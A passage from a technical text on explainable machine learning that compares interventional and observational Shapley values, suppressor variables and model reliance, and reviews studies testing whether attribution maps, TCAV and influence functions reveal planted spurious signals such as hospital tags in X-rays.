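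Suppose two features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The model is $f(x) = x_1$, so it never reads $x_2$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the average outputs are:

| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. Someone who knows that $x_2$ is 1 should expect $x_1$ to be about 0.8, and the observational version uses this information. The interventional scores are $(1, 0)$. The observational scores are

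$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.4$$

A developer checking whether the model uses $x_2$ could wrongly conclude from the score of 0.4 that it does. The interventional score of 0 could equally mislead a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about the output, by suggesting that $x_2$ carries none.

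### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues described interventional scores as "true to the model" and observational scores as "true to the data", and argued that the right choice depends on the application. They supported this with three datasets.

The first, with 25,535 people from the US health survey NHANES, was the source of the mortality model for which body mass index received credit in the observational scores, even though the model never used it. Including body mass index among the features to explain also lowered the scores of the four features the model did use, although the model had not changed. Chen's team suggest that observational scores could help reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, but they note that a simple correlation analysis could too.

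For the second dataset, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by one of the two kinds of score, then set the features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

This result was almost guaranteed. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and for a linear function with weights $\beta$ the interventional score is

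$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. This is exactly how much the log odds fall when feature $i$ moves to its average, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment is still a good illustration of why a rejected applicant needs interventional scores, since changing a feature that the bank's model never reads can't change the decision.

The third dataset recorded the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen's team chose 40 of the genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew the true causes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. When several genes rise and fall together, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be a cause. Interventional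 scores give the dropped genes no credit, while observational scores spread credit among correlated genes. Ranking genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 causes than ranking by interventional scores at every position in the list.

Changing the model worked about as well as changing the explanation. Elastic Net, another kind of linear regression, adds a penalty that spreads weight across correlated features. Interventional scores for the Elastic Net recovered more of the true genes than interventional scores for the Lasso, and about as many as the Lasso's observational scores. The observational scores took six hours to estimate on a laptop, whereas fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. But the simulated response was a plain sum, so this shortcut might not work when genes interact.

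### Arguments for interventional scores

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with observational averages when they introduced it in 2017. These are hard to compute, so their software approximated them with interventional averages, assuming that the features were independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the interventional averages were the right quantity, and that other researchers' attempts to improve SHAP were making it worse.

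Janzing's group treats a model's inputs as causes of its output. To find out how $x_1$ affects the output, they argue, an experimenter should set $x_1$ and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. Observing the value of $x_1$ is different because it also provides information about $x_2$. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program, and take an intervention to change only the numbers. Interventional scores therefore neither require nor provide knowledge of what causes what in the world.

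Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models. They defined the correct attribution as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, and interventional scores came closer to it than observational scores did. The experiments therefore measure how far observational scores depart from that standard, without testing whether the standard is right.

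Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue from an axiom they call Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. They fitted a Lasso to data on 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The observational scores were nonzero for the other seven as well. They warn that such scores could convince an auditor in a fairness analysis that a model uses a feature its developers had successfully excluded.

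They also found a practical problem with computing observational averages directly from the training examples that match the known values. When measurements are continuous, the only match may be the patient whose prediction is being explained. If each of a patient's values is unique in the data, whichever feature comes first in the order gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Including near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

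Sundararajan and Najmi's method, Baseline Shapley, fills in unknown features with values from a single baseline input. Features the model doesn't use always score zero, but the user has to choose the baseline, as with Integrated Gradients.

### Arguments for observational scores

The main objection to interventional scores is that they depend on how the model behaves on inputs that could never occur. If a dataset contains height in both centimetres and inches, filling in one independently of the other creates records in which the two heights disagree. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes such inputs as lying off the data manifold, the set of inputs consistent with the relationships in the data. The model has not been trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

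Frye's group tested how much this matters with synthetic data for which they knew the right explanation. Each of 10,000 points had 20 features. In ordinary points, the features were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the outliers, which made up 1 per cent of the data, the first five features were close to one of these values and the rest were close to the other. An outlier detector classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Interventional explanations failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Observational explanations failed much less often. This is good evidence against using interventional scores to explain what makes a point unusual compared with the rest of the data.

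In another experiment, on bias, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The old and new networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people. The new network's interventional score for sex was zero, but the observational scores were similar for both networks. They see this as evidence that a model's dependence on a sensitive feature can be hidden when the model infers that feature from others. The interventional score was still accurate in a narrow sense, since the new network no longer responded to the number entered for sex.

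In general, observational scores are the same for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. This is a serious weakness for some kinds of debugging, although Frye's group count it as a strength. Suppose one feature records snow and another records a wolf's face, and neither ever appears in the data without the other. One classifier uses only the snow feature and another uses only the face feature. Observational attribution splits the credit equally between the two features for both classifiers, so a developer can't tell from the scores which one relies on snow. Interventional attribution can separate them because it evaluates the classifiers on inputs such as a wolf's face without snow. Those inputs are off the manifold of the training data, but they are the ones on which the defect would cause mistakes.

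Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that neither version is satisfactory. They cite work by Slack and colleagues as evidence against interventional scores. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP's software used, so the explanations made the models look fair.

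Observational scores require estimates of how the features vary together for every possible set of known features, and there are $2^d$ such sets for $d$ features. They also change when somebody adds a redundant feature. Suppose the earlier dataset contains a third feature that is an exact copy of $x_2$. The model still returns $x_1$ alone, but Kumar's formulas now give

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.2) \approx 0.47, \qquad \phi_2 = \phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) \approx 0.27$$

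The two unused copies together get more credit than the only feature the model uses. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model by choosing different lists of features. One proposed remedy is to consider only orders that add causes before their effects, but the scores then depend on how much the user knows about the causes.

Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful when it suits the purpose. That answers the complaint that there are two versions, but it doesn't solve the problem with copied features, because a user who wants scores that are true to the data still has to decide which features to include.

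### When a model uses a feature that is unrelated to the label

Observational scores have a further limitation as a guide to the data, which suppressors make clear. Suppose one microphone records a voice $z$ plus the hum of a refrigerator $d$, and a second microphone records only the hum:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The task is to recover $z$. Let $z$ and $d$ be independent standard normal variables. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $z$ exactly. The second recording is a suppressor because it is independent of the voice but helps the model remove noise from the first.

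Take the input $(1, -1)$, for which the output is 2. The model is linear, so the interventional scores are $(1, 1)$. For the observational scores, knowing only $x_1 = 1$ gives an expected output of 0.5, because the voice accounts for half the variance in the first recording. Knowing only $x_2$ gives an expected output of 0. The scores are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) = 1.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0.5) = 0.75$$

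Both versions credit $x_2$, even though it is independent of the label. An explanation can evidently be "true to the data" and still credit a feature that isn't associated with the label.

Frye and colleagues showed that as a classifier approaches the best possible one, the observational value of a set of features approaches the true probability of the label given those features. A feature therefore receives credit whenever it improves a prediction made from some of the others, even if it is useless alone. To check this, they trained a model to predict from people's use of ten other drugs whether they had taken LSD, and then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with the single model's observational scores.

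Haufe and colleagues think explanations should meet a stricter condition, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that various methods give in a two-feature problem like the one with the microphones. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score. These include the gradient and permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when a feature's values are shuffled. Haufe's group add LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP to the list.

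They conclude that these methods can't support claims about the data, such as the claim that a gene is related to a disease. They extend this conclusion to checking models, because experts often judge a model by whether it relies on the features they would use themselves. A radiologist who saw a high score for tissue known to be unrelated to cancer might reject a sound model.

One can reply that the model does use $x_2$. If the second microphone failed and returned 0, the model's output would become $z + d$, and its mean squared error would rise from 0 to 1. A developer needs to know about this dependence, and an explanation that gave $x_2$ a score of zero would hide it. Removing $x_2$ would also make the model worse, since the best model with only the first microphone has an error of 0.5.

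Haufe and colleagues question what "using a feature" means in such cases. A louder refrigerator raises both recordings equally, so the model's output doesn't change and is statistically independent of $x_2$. Janzing's group distinguish real features from the numbers entered into the model, which resolves much of this disagreement. Changing the number entered for $x_2$ changes the output, and the interventional score correctly measures this effect. It doesn't measure the effect of changing the hum in the room, which leaves the output unchanged.

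A developer has to look at the data before treating a high score as a defect, as with the hiring model that gave weight to an applicant's sex. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent in the dataset, the same weights would mean the model was combining two separate sources of information.

Haufe and colleagues had earlier proposed a method, the linear activation pattern, that does give suppressors a score of zero in linear models. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. The table compares it with Shapley values in the two examples:

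| Method | Model $x_1$; $x_2$ unused but correlated with $x_1$ | Model $x_1 - x_2$; $x_2$ used but independent of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Observational Shapley values | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.25, 0.75) |
| Covariance with the output | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

Only interventional attribution assigns zero to the unused feature, and only covariance assigns zero to the feature unrelated to the label. Covariance would be a poor way to find which features a model uses, and it can also miss nonlinear associations.

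The same division affects how researchers evaluate explanations. Pixel flipping removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's performance drops, much like the occlusion test that Binder's group used. Wilming and colleagues show that this procedure assigns importance to suppressors too. An explanation that left out $x_2$ would score badly. That is appropriate if the explanation is supposed to describe the model, but not if a scientist wants to know which features are associated with the label.

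### Many models for one dataset

Even a perfect explanation of a single model can be weak evidence about the data, because other models may fit equally well and use different features. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical copies of a feature $x$ with variance 1, and the label is $x$ plus noise, also with variance 1. Every model of the form

$$f_a(x) = a x_1 + (1 - a) x_2, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

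makes the same predictions on this data. At the input $(1, 1)$, its interventional scores are $(a, 1 - a)$, which can be anything from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. Whether $x_1$ looks essential or irrelevant depends on which model the training procedure happened to produce. The Lasso in the leukaemia experiment had much the same problem with correlated genes.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that researchers use the term "variable importance" both for inference and for prediction. The paper concentrates on prediction, and uses the term "model reliance" for how much a model depends on a variable to be accurate. One way to measure this is to replace the variable with values from other, randomly chosen cases and divide the new error by the original error. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the variable. For $f_a$, replacing $x_1$ gives

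$$\frac{1 + 2a^2}{1} = 1 + 2a^2$$

A model that uses only $x_2$ has a ratio of 1, and a model that uses only $x_1$ has a ratio of 3.

The paper then studies a whole class of models and reports the lowest and highest reliance among those that predict nearly as well as the best. Here the range for $x_1$ is from 1 to 3, so the variable can be useful, but an equally good model can predict without it. If the lowest value were well above 1, every good model in the class would need the variable. That would be much stronger evidence about the data than a high score in one model, provided the class includes the right kinds of model.

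By contrast, the observational scores of the copies are $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every value of $a$. They are therefore stable across these models, but they don't reveal that each feature can replace the other.

Measuring the range of reliance on a feature over many models doesn't solve the problem of suppressors. In the microphone example, every linear model with a mean squared error below 0.5 must use $x_2$. The lowest reliance among the good models is therefore high, although $x_2$ is independent of the voice. The range shows that accurate prediction with these inputs requires the feature. This is a fact about the data, but it doesn't mean that the feature is associated with the label.

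### Recent uses in audits, monitoring and science

An auditor might check whether a model discriminates by looking at the Shapley value of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, show that this can fail with both interventional and observational Shapley values. In their example, $x_1$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the protected feature is $x_2 = x_1^2$, and the model uses only $x_1$. The interventional score for $x_2$ is zero because the model doesn't use it. The observational score is also zero, because positive and negative values of $x_1$ are equally likely for each value of $x_2$. Yet the output depends on the protected feature, since it varies more widely when $x_2$ is 4 than when it is 1.

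They instead compare all the explanations for two groups. They train a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict a person's group from the Shapley values of the first model's predictions. If it does better than chance, they conclude that the first model treats the groups differently. This can reveal differences that a comparison of outcomes would miss, such as when one feature raises a group's scores and another lowers them by the same amount.

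Two recent theses develop the approach. One of them, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), reports an AUC on US census data of 0.735 for telling White people from those recorded as "Other", and 0.598 for telling Black people from those of mixed race. The AUC for randomly assigned groups was 0.501, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

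An inspector can beat chance even when a model applies the same rule to everyone. In a linear model, everybody's interventional scores come from the same formula, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, so the inspector can succeed whenever the groups differ in a feature that the model uses. That feature might be a proxy for race or a qualification that the job requires. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) claims that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats groups differently, which is too strong if unequal treatment means applying different rules to people with the same features. An inspector's success is a good reason to investigate, and its coefficients can show which features to look at, but someone still has to judge whether using those features is justified.

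Mougan Navarro also compared the two kinds of Shapley value as inputs to the inspector and found practically no difference. In the income task, the AUC was 0.736438 with interventional scores and 0.736439 with observational ones. He presents this as evidence that the approach is robust to the choice. But both the model and the inspector were linear, and both kinds of score are linear functions of the same features, so they may contain the same information for a linear inspector. Nearly all the inspector's coefficients were also almost identical between the two versions, which suggests that the two calculations returned nearly the same scores. The result is therefore weak evidence of robustness for non-linear models, or for data where the two kinds of score clearly differ.

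The choice probably matters when developers use explanations to monitor a model after deployment. True labels often arrive late or not at all, so Mougan Navarro proposes watching for explanation shift, a change in the distribution of explanations between the training data and new data. The aim is to detect changes that affect the model and ignore those that don't. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the observational score of the unused feature is $0.4 x_2$. If the average of $x_2$ rises by 1 in new data and $x_1$ stays the same, the average score rises by 0.4 although the model's outputs don't change. A monitor based on observational scores could then falsely report that the model's behaviour had changed, whereas the interventional scores would stay the same.

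Choosing between the two versions is not enough for scientists who use attributions to look for new relationships. A gene with a high score might cause the disease, be correlated with a cause, result from the disease, or be a suppressor that only removes noise from another measurement. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. In the microphone example, the first recording is a joint effect of the voice and the hum, so once a model has that recording, the hum becomes informative about the voice, although the two are unrelated. Someone who sees only the scores, without knowing how the recordings were made, could miss that this is why $x_2$ gets credit and might look for a connection between refrigerators and speech.

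## Finding defects in a model with explanations

Gradients and interventional scores depend on the model, so a developer could in principle use them to tell a sound classifier from a defective one. Researchers test this by planting a known defect in a model and checking whether the explanations lead anyone to it. The results depend heavily on whether the person already suspects the defect. For example, it is much easier to confirm that a model relies on the hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray than to discover this without having thought of tags.

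### Faults in data, models and inputs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) sorts faults by where they arise. Training data can contain spurious correlations or wrong labels. A coding error can reset some of a model's weights or keep a layer fixed when it should be learning. After training, a model can fail on inputs that come from a different source than the training images or were prepared differently.

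The team created a spurious correlation by pasting every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When given only the backgrounds, the network labelled skies as "bird" and forests as "dog" with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The team then computed maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with two masks that represented a correct explanation.

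The strict mask marked the whole background and none of the animal. For thirteen of the methods, SSIM with this mask was between 0.44 and 0.70. The team made the relaxed mask by multiplying the strict mask by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. SSIM with the relaxed mask ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the team concluded that the methods can identify a spurious background.

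The relaxed mask is a lenient standard because it depends partly on the method being scored. An edge detector would probably score well too, since it marks much the same edges in a forest whether or not a dog is in front of it. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under random noise, scored 0.98 with the relaxed mask and only 0.075 with the strict one. The team also didn't compare these maps with maps of the same pictures from a network without the defect, so the result doesn't show whether the methods would have marked the forest anyway.

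Attribution maps did little to help find wrong labels. When the team flipped 10 per cent of the training labels, the maps of mislabeled pictures had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.99 to the maps from a correctly trained network, depending on the method. Self-influence looked more promising in a small trial with 50 examples, where the team had to check 11 per cent of the training set on average. Guided Backpropagation and related methods failed to detect reset weights because they barely respond to a network's upper layers.

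The team also looked at inputs from a different source than the training data. They generated explanations for Fashion MNIST pictures of clothing using a network trained on such pictures, then using networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. For the gradient, the maps from the right and wrong networks had an SSIM between 0.57 and 0.70, but their rank correlations were within 0.003 of zero. The maps looked fairly similar even though their pixel rankings were unrelated, so a person could miss a mismatch that a program would detect. This is only indirect evidence about spotting strange inputs, because a developer with an odd picture usually has no second network for comparison.

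### What people did with the maps

In the same study, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list were asked to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 per cent had some experience with machine learning. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

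One of the models was sound, and another was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees. The table gives the median rating for these two models, with the mean in brackets.

| Maps shown | Sound model | Model trained on planted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
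| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

People rated the defective model much lower than the sound one when shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but slightly higher when shown Integrated Gradients maps. Most participants said the defective model's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that even if a method can mark a spurious background, it may not lead to reliable decisions.

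Participants were much firmer in rejecting models with the other defects, which were a randomly reset top layer, training on random labels, and dogs of breeds that the model had never learned. They rejected these models mainly because the predictions were wrong. Anyone who knows dogs can spot the error when a model calls a beagle a pug. The researchers caution that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

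The model with planted backgrounds was harder to detect this way, because its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures. But someone who sees beagles only in canyons and pugs only on highways might become suspicious without any map. No group in the study saw the pictures and predictions alone, so we can't tell how much of the lower rating came from the maps.

### A test with matched pairs

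In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) filled several of these gaps. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images.

The team planted three signals, each in the training pictures of only one class: a small text tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The three tasks were judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed.

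Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, so the team measured reliance directly. Let $x$ be a picture without the signal, $x^{+}$ the same picture with the signal added, and $j$ the class that the signal went with in training. The spurious score is

$$P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $f$ gives the model's answer. This is the share of pictures whose answer switches to class $j$ when somebody adds the signal, among those that the model had assigned to another class. The team called a model defective if its score for one of the signals was above 0.85, and sound if its scores for all signals and classes were below 0.1. This gave them matched pairs, with evidence of the defect that did not depend on any explanation.

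They then used SSIM to make four comparisons:

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The defective model's map of a picture with the signal, and a mask that marks only the signal | The method points to the signal |
| Cause for concern | Both models' maps of a picture without the signal | The maps give no warning |
| False alarm | Both models' maps of a picture with the signal | The sound model looks defective |
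| False alarm against the mask | The sound model's map of a picture with the signal, and the mask | The method points to a signal that the model doesn't use |

The known-signal score resembles what the 2020 study measured. On its own, it makes the methods look useful. The next table shows both this score and the false-alarm score for the tag, measured against the same mask. The number before each slash is for models that rely on the tag, and the number after is for models that don't.

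| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the gradient maps of models that ignored the tag resembled the mask more closely than those of models that relied on the tag. A developer who took this resemblance as a sign of a defect would tend to identify the wrong model as defective. With SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the maps of models that relied on the tag resembled the mask more closely for dogs, but only by 0.03 and 0.02.

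### Why one method can have the best and worst scores

Guided Backpropagation had the highest known-signal score on all three tasks, and also the highest false-alarm scores. Both scores are high because it tends to recover the visible outlines in a picture. A printed tag has sharp edges, so it shows up in the map whether or not the model relies on it. This counts as a correct detection when the model relies on the tag and as a false alarm otherwise.

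An edge detector, the extreme case, returns the same map for both models, so its known-signal score must equal its false-alarm score against the mask, however high both are. The gap between the two scores is therefore more informative than either score alone.

By that standard, Guided Backpropagation did no worse than the others. Its gaps were 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, larger than the gradient's on every task, so its maps contain some information about whether the model uses the tag. But a developer usually has only one model and no sound version to compare it with. The maps of sound dog classifiers scored 0.81, higher than the 0.76 for defective knee classifiers, so no single cut-off would separate sound models from defective ones across tasks.

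SSIM may exaggerate the problem. Agreement in blank areas raises the score, and a tag covers only a small part of a picture, so a map that is dark almost everywhere will score as similar to the mask even if it hardly marks the tag. This could account for some of the high false-alarm scores and some of the high known-signal scores, which is another reason to rely on the gap between them.

### Blurred backgrounds

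Known-signal scores for the blurred background were only 0.13 to 0.35, even though the experimenters knew what to look for. One likely reason is that attribution methods score individual pixels, while blur is a relationship between neighbouring pixels. An attribution map can mark the background, but it can't show whether the model responded to the background's sharpness, colour or contents.

A table in the paper's appendix seems to measure the same thing for models that rely on blur in hand X-rays, but it gives different scores, from 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper doesn't explain why. The paper's conclusion about blur does agree with a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues report that this study also found attribution methods ineffective for artifacts that people can't readily see.

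### Signals that nobody suspects

An engineer who hasn't thought of tags may happen to look only at pictures without them. A small example shows why these pictures can hide the defect completely. Let $h$ be the strength of a genuine sign of disease and $t$ the contrast of the tag, which is 0 when there is no tag and 1 when there is. Suppose the sound and defective models are

$$S_0 = h, \qquad S_1 = h + 2\,\text{ReLU}(t - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

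In a picture without a tag, the ReLU is off and stays off when $t$ changes slightly. Both models therefore have gradient $(1, 0)$ with respect to $(h, t)$, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns $(h, 0)$ for both. Since the explanations are identical, by the invariance argument a developer who relies on them can only guess whether the model is defective. In a picture with a tag, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ for the sound model and $(1, 2)$ for the defective one, and Integrated Gradients gives the tag scores of 0 and 1, respectively.

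Two real networks also differ in ways unrelated to the tag, so their maps won't be identical. For pictures without the tag, the SSIM between the sound and defective models' maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown signal. For the gradient, the scores alone aren't enough to support this, because by the team's rule of thumb an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means two maps look only weakly alike.

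A stronger reason for the study's conclusion is that the defect may not be what makes two maps differ. Two sound networks trained from different random seeds would also produce different maps, and the study doesn't report how different. Even if the defect did change the map, an engineer looking at the map for an image without a tag couldn't tell that the defect involved a tag.

### Concepts and training examples

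Concept scores explicitly require a prior suspicion, because the user has to supply the concept. When the team gave TCAV examples of the tag or the stripes, its scores showed which models relied on them. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the attribution methods, but it failed to detect reliance on blur even when the team tested for it.

To imitate an engineer who does not suspect a defect, the team tested only the six parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between the sound and defective models. This is weaker evidence than showing that the scores are the same, but it is consistent with how the method works, since there is no particular reason for a wrist score to change when a model starts using a tag.

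ACE, a method that finds candidate concepts automatically, doesn't reliably solve this problem. It cuts pictures into segments and groups similar ones, so it can propose a tag as a concept only if the tag ends up in a segment of its own. Segmentation isolated the tag in just 25 per cent of the examples tested, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

The training-example rankings came from influence functions. When the test picture had a tag, more of the top-ranked training pictures had tags if the model relied on tags than if it didn't. An engineer could notice this, provided she chose a test picture with a tag and knew that tags mattered.

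The same-class test of these rankings can make a defective model look better, because its results improved when models relied on a planted tag. Every training picture with the tag belonged to one class, so a model that matches pictures by tag also matches them by class. An engineer could mistake the improvement for a sign that the model had learned the right features.

### A study with 200 people

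The 2022 study also included a larger experiment with people, this time with a control group that saw only the predictions. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the others nothing. Participants again rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on the same scale from 1 to 5. The table shows median ratings.

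| Explanation | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: defective model | Warned: sound model | Warned: defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasize that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the defective model, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. This is right if rejection means a median below 3. But unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the defective model one point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. These explanations seem to have made some participants uneasy about the defective model without persuading them to reject it.

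With influence functions, however, unwarned participants gave both models a 3, so the rankings lowered their opinion of the sound model as well. If the experiment had shown people only defective models, the low rating would have looked like a success.

This may be partly why explanations seemed so much more useful in the wolf experiment. Every student there judged a defective model, so general suspicion could only help.

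### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores from complete and linear attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, may not contain the answer a user is looking for. Better displays or more training for users would therefore not solve every problem with attribution scores. Their theorem shows when the answer is missing.

Choose an input $x$, one of its features $j$, and a distance $\delta$. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two patterns, $g_0$ or $g_1$, the model's output follows as feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction. For example, the output might rise under $g_0$ and fall under $g_1$. The developer may use any rule that takes only the attribution scores and returns a verdict. The theorem states that

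$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of accepting $g_0$ across all models that follow $g_0$, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of picking $g_1$ across all models that follow $g_1$. Tossing a coin already achieves equality.

The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must sometimes lie more than $\delta$ from the input, as a black image or a sample of training data normally does. The class of possible models must also include functions that follow $g_0$ or $g_1$ near the input and can take any piecewise linear form further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and attribution methods recover their behaviour correctly.

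To see why the theorem holds, consider a model that responds only to feature $j$. Linearity lets us treat the feature on its own, and completeness then fixes its score:

$$\phi_j = f(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f(X_j)]$$

Here $X_j$ is the feature's value at the baseline. The first term depends on the model's output at the input, but the second depends on its outputs elsewhere. Changing the function far from the input can therefore give the score any value without changing the model's outputs near the input. So a model that follows $g_0$ can get the same score as one that follows $g_1$.

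The two bank models gave an applicant's income the same score, although a small raise helped under one and hurt under the other. Those models were piecewise linear, but smooth functions can behave the same way. With a baseline of 0, both $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ give the feature a score of 1 at $x = 1$, but the slope of $g$ there is −1. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature will increase the output.

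A score of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature either. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's overall result. The theorem shows that such a conclusion needs further support.

To address the concern that these counterexamples are contrived, the paper also considers a simple family of one-feature polynomials, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, for a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. The plain gradient always gives the correct slope, and the paper proves that it can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

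### Small changes and removal

The theorem concerns changes near the input, but someone debugging an X-ray classifier often wants to know how the output would change without the tag. When a feature acts on its own, a complete score equals this change exactly. For example, both $f$ and $g$ fall by 1 when $x$ goes from 1 to 0, and $x$ gets a score of 1 in both.

When features act together, the score can fail here too. Let $t$ be 1 if a picture has a tag and $s$ be 1 if it shows a sign of disease, and compare two models:

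$$f_{\text{both}} = ts, \qquad f_{\text{either}} = t + s - ts$$

The output of $f_{\text{both}}$ is 1 only if the tag and the sign are both present, whereas the output of $f_{\text{either}}$ is 1 if at least one is. For an X-ray with both, and a baseline with neither, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ for each model. Yet removing the tag lowers the output of $f_{\text{both}}$ from 1 to 0 and leaves $f_{\text{either}}$ unchanged. Adding a tag to a healthy patient's X-ray makes $f_{\text{either}}$ predict disease, while $f_{\text{both}}$ still predicts none. A developer can't tell from the scores which of these two defects the model has.

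The gradient distinguishes the two models, since it is $(1, 1)$ for $f_{\text{both}}$ and $(0, 0)$ for $f_{\text{either}}$. But the difference is unhelpful, because the zero gradient makes $f_{\text{either}}$ appear not to use the tag, even though it predicts disease whenever a tag is present.

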